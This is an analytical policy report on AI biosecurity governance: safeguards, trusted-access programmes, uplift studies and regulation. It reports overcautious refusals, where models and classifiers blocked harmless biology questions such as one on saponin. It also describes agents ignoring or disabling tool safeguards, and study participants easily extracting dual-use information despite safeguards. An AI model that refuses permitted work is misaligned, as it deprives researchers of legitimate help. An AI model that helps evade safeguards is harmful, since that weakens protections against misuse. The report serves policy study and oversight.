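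Expert meetings have also changed their emphasis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a June 2025 roundtable of more than 50 experts, including officials and congressional staff. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, partnered on and funded the roundtable. Participants worried that testing was too slow. One pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had been published in 2024 and examined models created in 2022.

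Some participants wanted findings made public for accountability and sensitive details shared through a protected channel. The 2024 request had no protected channel. The federation lists managed access graded by risk as a policy option, but does not say that the participants endorsed it.

By July 2026 AI companies had firmer evidence for the concern they had raised in 2024. The Frontier Model Forum cites evaluations in which AI agents chose and operated biological tools, at least at a basic level. It warns that agents might restore abilities that a developer had filtered out, or rebuild a restricted tool from published papers. Experiments also suggest that safeguards inside a single tool are not enough, because an agent can ignore or disable them. The forum recommends that the agent's developer, the tool's developer and the system's operator each add protections. These findings make leaving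 data out of training and restricting individual tools look less effective than they did in 2024, and strengthen the case for controls that an agent cannot remove, such as secure data storage and checks on DNA orders.

### The five questions for design tools

Governments and research groups consulted tool developers, biosecurity specialists and AI companies. Large drug companies' views are much less visible, although the data tiers would apply to them. These companies could say how many of their projects would need data at levels 3 and 4, and how much a month's delay would cost. Farm and public health laboratories, which would have to deal with level 1, also deserve to be consulted.

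The White House set its computing threshold almost a year before the institute asked its main questions about design tools. The replies arrived early enough to influence a future rule, but the change of president ended the effort before anyone wrote one. Spiez showed that consultation can start earlier when it asked a drug-discovery company about misuse before any government had proposed a rule.

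The president decided on the threshold and its removal. Since then, developers have decided what to leave out of training and who gets access to their models, usually without having to explain their choices to anyone. An independent board would take over some of these decisions, but Congress would have to give it authority over private laboratories.

Spiez and the journal handled dangerous information better than the institute did in its request, because reviewers could read details withheld from the public. Conflicts of interest were harder to manage. Developers profit from keeping their tools closed, academics benefit from free access, and biosecurity groups may gain funding from new controls. EBRC's panel of outside experts would help if it included people who use the tools to develop medicines.

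The threshold placed little burden on developers, and there is no evidence that it prevented any harm. Leaving out virus data has made some models worse at tasks involving viruses, for vaccine researchers as well as for attackers, and retraining has partly reversed this. Nobody has measured the burden of managed access to design tools or the benefit of data tiers. Bloomfield and colleagues call for systematic tests of how adding and removing particular datasets changes a model's abilities. A government could pay for those tests before restricting any data, and run them in a secure environment so that attackers could not learn from the results which data to look for.

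## General-purpose AI models and access for working biologists

AI companies decide which biology questions their chatbots will answer and what professionals must do to ask more, much as companies control access to restricted protein design tools. These decisions affect far more people than the limits on design tools do, because scientists use general-purpose models to search papers, write code, plan experiments and draft grant applications. In effect, a few AI companies have written rules for biology. They restrict certain subjects, check applicants and ban people who break the terms, and they can change these rules overnight without asking for comments.

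### How the safeguards work

Developers train models to decline dangerous requests or answer them only in general terms. Persistent users can sometimes get round that training, so developers add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange for restricted subjects. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the classifier on Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. The classifier follows written rules about what to allow. When it detects a restricted request, the system sends the question to a less capable model, which answers instead. Anthropic adds a safety margin, so the classifier also stops some questions that are very probably harmless.

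Companies also monitor accounts over time, because a question that seems harmless alone may look suspicious alongside earlier ones. Anthropic lists offline monitoring, threat investigations and payments to outsiders who find weaknesses among its measures against chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI offers up to $50,000 for a general method of defeating ChatGPT's biosafety safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service. Safeguards on the model may not be enough, because, as Chan and colleagues point out, software that lets a model plan and use tools can get it to give help it would otherwise refuse. A company therefore has to test the whole system.

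OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run trusted-access programmes for professionals, similar to managed access to design tools. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation to prove its identity, describe a research purpose that fits its mission and use the model only for work that OpenAI has approved, such as vaccine development. It also asks the organisation to confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider threats and a named person who oversees the access. The organisation must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion without a refund, and the terms include no appeal.

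These conditions resemble the US rules for laboratories that hold select agents, including the concern about insiders. But those laboratories work under published regulations that went through public comment, and they can appeal if officials deny or revoke their registration. OpenAI can change its terms by posting a new version on its website. A university with a compliance office will also find the conditions easier to meet than a three-person start-up.

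Access for biologists opened slowly in 2026. In August Anthropic offered 10,000 scientists free or discounted subscriptions, but researchers in biology and chemistry could not use its Fable models for professional work. By November vetted life scientists could apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2 (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*). By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to check for misuse, which is hard for a drug company to accept when its questions may reveal an unpatented molecule. Anthropic is building a version that monitors data stored in the customer's own systems, which would largely solve the problem.

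### Who advises the companies

Anthropic rewrote its classifier's rules in the summer of 2026 after asking unnamed experts inside and outside the company for comments. AI companies also use specialist evaluators such as SecureBio and Red Queen Bio, according to a 2026 Financial Times story. In the same story, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says drug companies already have protocols for handling dangerous material and AI companies can "piggyback on those protocols". This is a sensible way to use the drug industry's knowledge, since a laboratory's existing safety checks are better evidence of its purpose than what it writes on a form, but it favours established companies over new ones.

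A company that consults experts does not have to meet the requirements for balance and openness that apply to federal advisory committees. The evaluators depend on the companies for business and early access to models, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms. They also get more work when the risk looks serious, so it is hard to say whether their interests lead them to overstate or understate it. The pool of specialists is small, and people move between organizations. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, who led one of the main uplift studies at the data company Scale AI, has worked at OpenAI since June 2026, the Hindustan Times reports.

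The companies also have commercial interests in biology. Anthropic has built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area and bought the biotechnology firm Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026). Anthropic says the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery, but the company wants to develop treatments for rare diseases. It therefore decides which outside drug researchers may use its best model while planning drug research of its own. This gives it a commercial incentive to restrict access, but it also has one to grant access, because it loses a customer whenever it turns a biologist away.

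### What the uplift experiments measured

The restrictions rest on the belief that AI gives people dangerous abilities they could not easily get elsewhere. Researchers have tested this by giving some people AI models and others only the internet, then comparing how well they do.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on work they could do at a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds, did longer coding tasks with or without AI. The eight sets of tasks included troubleshooting virology experiments, and some participants had up to 13 hours.

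Novices with AI were reportedly 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and the true figure probably lies between 2.6 and 6.9. That figure is probably a ratio of odds, because accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. Novices with AI still got most answers wrong, but the tests were hard enough that trained biologists struggled too. On four of the tests, the researchers could compare novices using AI with experts using only the internet, and the novices did better on three.

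About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use-relevant information from the models despite the safeguards. The models working alone also often outperformed the novices using them, which suggests that people with more practice at using AI would gain more. The study is good evidence that in 2025 a chatbot could supply knowledge that had been hard to find, but it did not test whether the novices could use that knowledge in a laboratory.

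*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The researchers asked ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to make *E. coli* produce proinsulin, which the body converts into insulin. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Over three days, each person had to insert a loop of DNA into the bacteria, grow them and switch on the proinsulin gene.

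On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference and four of the ten people succeeded, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five with AI had succeeded. The paper reports three of five for the group without AI, but it describes one success and then one more, which adds up to two.

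Romero-Severson and colleagues called the study a pilot and did not claim to have proved uplift. Experts helped participants who got stuck, which made the groups harder to compare, and the researchers concluded that the task was too easy to separate the groups well. They learned more by watching the participants work. An earlier version of ChatGPT that used video and sound kept giving people instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but its long answers slowed people down.

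The strongest laboratory evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to work with or without AI for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants received safety training but no instruction in biology. They had to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus of a type that laboratories use to carry genes. These tasks model the steps someone might take to build a virus from its genetic code. The AI companies' safety classifiers were off, so the AI group had more help than ordinary customers would have had.

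Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. People with AI did somewhat better on the intermediate steps, leading at 21 of 22, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made someone about 1.3 times as likely to complete the core sequence. If 66 novices in 1,000 could finish unaided, 87 could finish with AI. But the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.4 times.

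Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and those with AI found it less helpful as the weeks passed. The models gave good instructions for growing cells but often suggested wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Together with the computer-based study, these results suggest that the need for hands-on skill protected the public more than a lack of information did.

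These results do not settle how dangerous current models are, because the participants used models from 2024 and 2025. A trial that takes eight weeks to run and six months to publish will always cover an older model. Anthropic says that Fable 5 can now outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Its own assessments suggest that the model could give a malicious user "significant uplift", but outsiders cannot easily check such tests.

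The trials also tested beginners, while a trained scientist may benefit from AI in quite different ways, such as by quickly learning a neighbouring field. Steph Guerra of RAND told the Financial Times that researchers "can't test someone actually building a bioweapon", which would be the most relevant experiment.

Some companies instead test whether a model helps people write better attack plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a pre-release study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. People with a little scientific training wrote plans with or without the model, and specialists graded them without knowing which writers had used it. The graders sometimes rated the model's instructions as equal to an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement only for radiological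 weapons. The result is useful, though the quality of a plan is a weak guide to whether its author could carry it out.

Many security specialists see more risk than these measurements show. In an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 specialists in the field, 70% thought that AI already made a bioweapon meaningfully more likely or would within two to three years (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). They may be right, since models are improving quickly, but the Stanford microbiologist David Relman says that scientists have not yet reached a consensus on the level of risk.

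### What blocked questions cost researchers

Working biologists notice AI safeguards when a model refuses a routine question. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), the researcher Bede Constantinides describes a week in which Claude Opus refused test questions about the structure of DNA and the meaning of "k-mer", a standard term for a short stretch of sequence, but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. If his account is typical, the safeguards were blocking harmless questions while allowing ones they should have blocked, and making them stricter or looser would not have fixed both problems.

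In September 2026 Constantinides and his colleague Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, compared models on a real problem, at a total cost of $4.59. Laboratories that search a patient's sample for microbes often want to remove the patient's own cells first, and one method uses saponin, a soap-like plant chemical, and an enzyme. Quick asked the models how saponin acts on cell membranes and why the method works best in a very salty solution. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. Quick marked the Opus 5 answer at 75%, and the open-weight models scored between 60% and 85%.

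The test shows that the strictest model can block a harmless question about diagnosing infections that its free competitors answer well. It used only one question, graded by the person who wrote it, so it cannot rank the models or show how often Opus 5.5 refuses.

Broader figures come mainly from the companies. Anthropic chose to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. At launch, Anthropic said its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. An average over all users doesn't show the effect on a small group. If biologists accounted for 3% of sessions and the classifier interrupted all of theirs and no one else's, the average would be only 3%, but the model would be useless for biology.

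In August Anthropic retrained the classifier, and biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its own tests. Students, patients and doctors gained most. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so professional drug developers benefited little. OpenAI also concedes, in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

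None of these numbers measures the false-refusal rate, the share of harmless biology questions that a model blocks. Biologists who do not work for the companies could measure it without much difficulty by collecting several hundred real questions from laboratories, marking the harmless ones, and counting how many each new model refuses. NIST's test of DNA screening software, which includes both harmless and dangerous sequences, could serve as a template. With published rates, companies would know which rules to fix, and customers would have a reason to choose the more precise model.

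### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models weaken the case for restriction, even with their safeguards intact. If an open-weight model answers a question as well as a restricted model would, the restricted model's refusal protects nobody. It burdens people who follow the rules, such as a hospital scientist who loses an afternoon finding another model.

The companies reply that their best models can do things the free ones cannot, and restricting those abilities gives governments time to prepare. If open models match an ability a year after the leading company has it, for example, governments gain a year. That year would be useful in the United States because the rule on checking DNA orders does not take full effect until October 2027, and screening would still work against someone with an unrestricted model.

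Both arguments suggest that before a company restricts a subject, it could check whether freely available models already give equally good answers, and repeat the check as those models improve. The check would clearly not have justified restricting Quick's saponin question, but it might justify restricting help with making a virus more transmissible. Results for the most dangerous subjects would have to stay confidential, because an attacker could use a public list to choose which model to download.

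A law against releasing capable open-weight models would close the gap more directly, but it would also take away tools that laboratories in poorer countries can afford and that any scientist can inspect. The law would do little about models that developers in other countries publish.

### Five cases with no clear answer

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic's September 2026 report on abuse of its models, includes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries.

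| Research | Reason for concern | Reason for doubt | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain | Aimed to make the virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity, at a military institute | Could help develop vaccines; the researchers appeared to be civilians | The classifier blocked the grant application; Claude later helped edit research documents |
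| Bird flu adapting to mammals | Could produce a strain with pandemic potential; the group probably had the viruses | Credible institution; could help spot dangerous natural strains | Planning and data analysis, on weaker models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Studied viral genes that disable immune defences | Aimed to weaken the virus | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
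| Animal venoms | Could yield paralysing agents | Aimed to find painkillers and other medicines | Helped build a catalogue and design software |
| Redesigned toxins | The user asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports | Mostly described as medical research | Helped with the designs and the reports |

Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases. It shared its findings on the chikungunya research with government authorities and other AI companies. Anthropic said it banned the users in the venom and toxin cases because they were in regions where it does not sell its models, a rule that let it act without deciding whether the science was dangerous.

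Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times that the company did not know whether the chikungunya work "was meant to be weaponised", but found it concerning that a military institution was doing it (Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Military involvement is a reason to look closely, but by itself it is weak evidence of weapons work, since the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick also studies dangerous pathogens for defence. Vague descriptions of a toxin are more suspicious, but a scientist may use them to protect a patent or obey a secrecy rule.

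Anthropic said it chose caution because missing a real weapons project could be catastrophic. If investigators think one such project in 50 serves a weapons programme, banning all 50 groups would cut off 49 ordinary ones to hinder one. That could still be right if the one group might cause an epidemic and the ban hindered it. In the chikungunya case, the operator of the service the scientists used was back within days, so the ban achieved little. The information Anthropic passed to the authorities was probably more useful, since a government can combine it with intelligence that no company has.

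Anthropic's report is valuable because companies can see research plans that governments and inspectors cannot, and Anthropic was, as far as it knew, the first to publish such evidence. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders still cannot check any of the company's judgements. Anthropic withheld the names to protect scientists who may be innocent, which is a good reason, but the secrecy also protects it from criticism if it was wrong.

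Two experts read the report before its release. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official now at the Council on Strategic Risks, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the CDC, said the cases supported concerns about bad actors using AI covertly. Both went further than Anthropic, which did not assert that anyone intended harm. Their backgrounds suit the security question, but the company also needed an independent poxvirus researcher to judge whether an orthopoxvirus proposal was normal science.

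A US university proposing the chikungunya experiment for federal funding would now face an institutional review and then a federal one. By contrast, Anthropic's own investigators decided these cases, and the report describes no way for a banned user to appeal. A small outside panel could hear appeals. Its members would need to see the conversations in confidence, and could overturn a ban or advise the company to go to the authorities. The panel would be of little use to someone hiding their identity, but it would help a legitimate scientist whom the company had misjudged.

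Anthropic concluded that classifiers alone cannot separate medical research on toxins from harmful research, and that it can safely offer its strongest biological abilities only to verified users. The cases support the first conclusion well. The second also describes a product Anthropic sells, so it deserves an independent check.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Union has gone further than the United States in turning such company practices into public rules. Its 2024 AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which began in September 2024. More than 1,000 participants, including AI developers, small companies, academics, safety specialists, copyright holders and civil society groups, commented on three drafts. The European Commission published the final text in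 July 2025, about two months late.

The process was more open than any the companies run themselves, but access was unequal. Model developers had separate workshops with the thirteen experts in charge, and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that this gave large companies privileged influence. Developers do know best what a test costs and whether it is feasible, but the complaint would be weaker if the scientists who use the models had also had separate workshops. Most of the experts worked in computer science, law or policy, so biology was one topic among many.

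The code's chapter on safety applies to the most capable models. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the general threshold in President Biden's revoked order. Developers that sign must assess four risks: loss of control over the AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. For biology, they must consider whether the model makes it much easier to obtain or use a weapon, or makes an attack much worse. They must test for this, usually with independent evaluators, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

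Signing is voluntary, but it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. From August 2026 the Commission could fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaching the underlying duties. The code may already influence practice elsewhere, since the framework OpenAI published in May 2026 covers the same four risks.

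The code is meant to prevent harm, and it sets no limit on how much legitimate biology a safeguard may block. A company whose model refuses every question about viruses would easily satisfy the biological part. The Commission could correct this by asking signatories to report how often their models refuse legitimate questions, alongside their safety tests.

The Act's research exemption also does not help biologists who meet a refusal, because it does not oblige any company to answer their questions. It covers AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, which spares researchers paperwork on the tools they build. A university's protein model can qualify, as can one that a drug company trains for its own laboratories. ChatGPT and Claude cannot, because their developers sell them for general use. The provision also exempts some of the specialised biological models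 that worried respondents to the 2024 US consultation, however dangerous their abilities.

### American proposals and their authors

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a framework for governments, which the Congressional Research Service summarises. Under it, leading developers would test their models for four catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, reduce those risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. The framework also covers ways for society to withstand the biological and cyber threats that AI may speed up.

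One objection is that a company should not write its own rules. Anthropic already tests its models and publishes reports, so a law requiring this would cost it little while burdening newer rivals, a common form of regulatory capture. A rule that limited advanced biological abilities to verified users would go further and shut out open-weight models with those abilities, because their developers cannot verify users after release. Companies that sell access to closed models would then lose their cheapest competitors.

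A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to propose agency oversight of itself, as Anthropic has. The large DNA suppliers had similarly mixed motives when they asked for binding screening rules. Whether Anthropic's proposal serves the public depends on details such as who chooses the tests, whether the agency can stop a release, and whether small developers get help with the cost. Lawmakers should get advice on those points from people who would not have to comply.

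Outside the AI companies, support is growing for replacing the current voluntary consultations between AI laboratories and federal officials with government review. Bettelheim and Owens suggest that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could play a leading role. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told them that the public needs to know somebody is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks. One Senate bill, S. 3952, would have NIST write standards and evaluation tools for AI and also addresses the use of AI to develop biological threats. Another, S. 4363, would update the government's assessment of biological threats. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before the new session begins in January 2027.

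The US government already influences who gets access, with little public procedure. Anthropic is working with federal officials to set up its programme for life scientists. Earlier in 2026, it restored access to its Mythos 5 model for a set of US organisations after the government lifted export controls. Officials may have had good reasons, but biologists outside those organisations had no draft rule to comment on.

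### The five questions for AI access

AI companies consulted biosecurity specialists, evaluators and former officials, and Anthropic also looked to the drug industry's safety protocols. Diagnostic laboratories, academic microbiologists and small biotechnology firms had less say, although the models' refusals affect them most. The EU consulted a wider range of people, but few of them took part as biologists.

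Anthropic set strict limits first and then took advice on loosening them, as NIH did with recombinant DNA. Its first large correction took about two months, compared with two and a half years for NIH. A company can learn quickly because it sees every blocked question. But Fable's users discovered the limits when they ran into them, whereas the Asilomar scientists announced their pause and debated the terms for ending it.

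AI companies decide what their models block, and only the EU has given a public authority clear power to penalise a developer that handles biosecurity risks badly. No public authority reviews refusals. Regulators could require companies to let users appeal refusals, while leaving the decisions to the companies.

Chatbot conversations can contain trade secrets, personal data or dangerous knowledge, so companies cannot simply publish the evidence for banning a user. Confidential review by outsiders is the best available compromise. It would also reduce the conflict of interest that arises when a company judges scientists who may be its customers or competitors.

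No regulator counts the time scientists lose when AI models block their work, the weaker tools they end up using, or the projects they quietly move to other models. Blocking did limit the help that some scientists in Anthropic's report received. One bird flu researcher, for example, could use only the company's weakest models. Whether that prevented any harm depends on the researcher's intentions, which Anthropic does not know.
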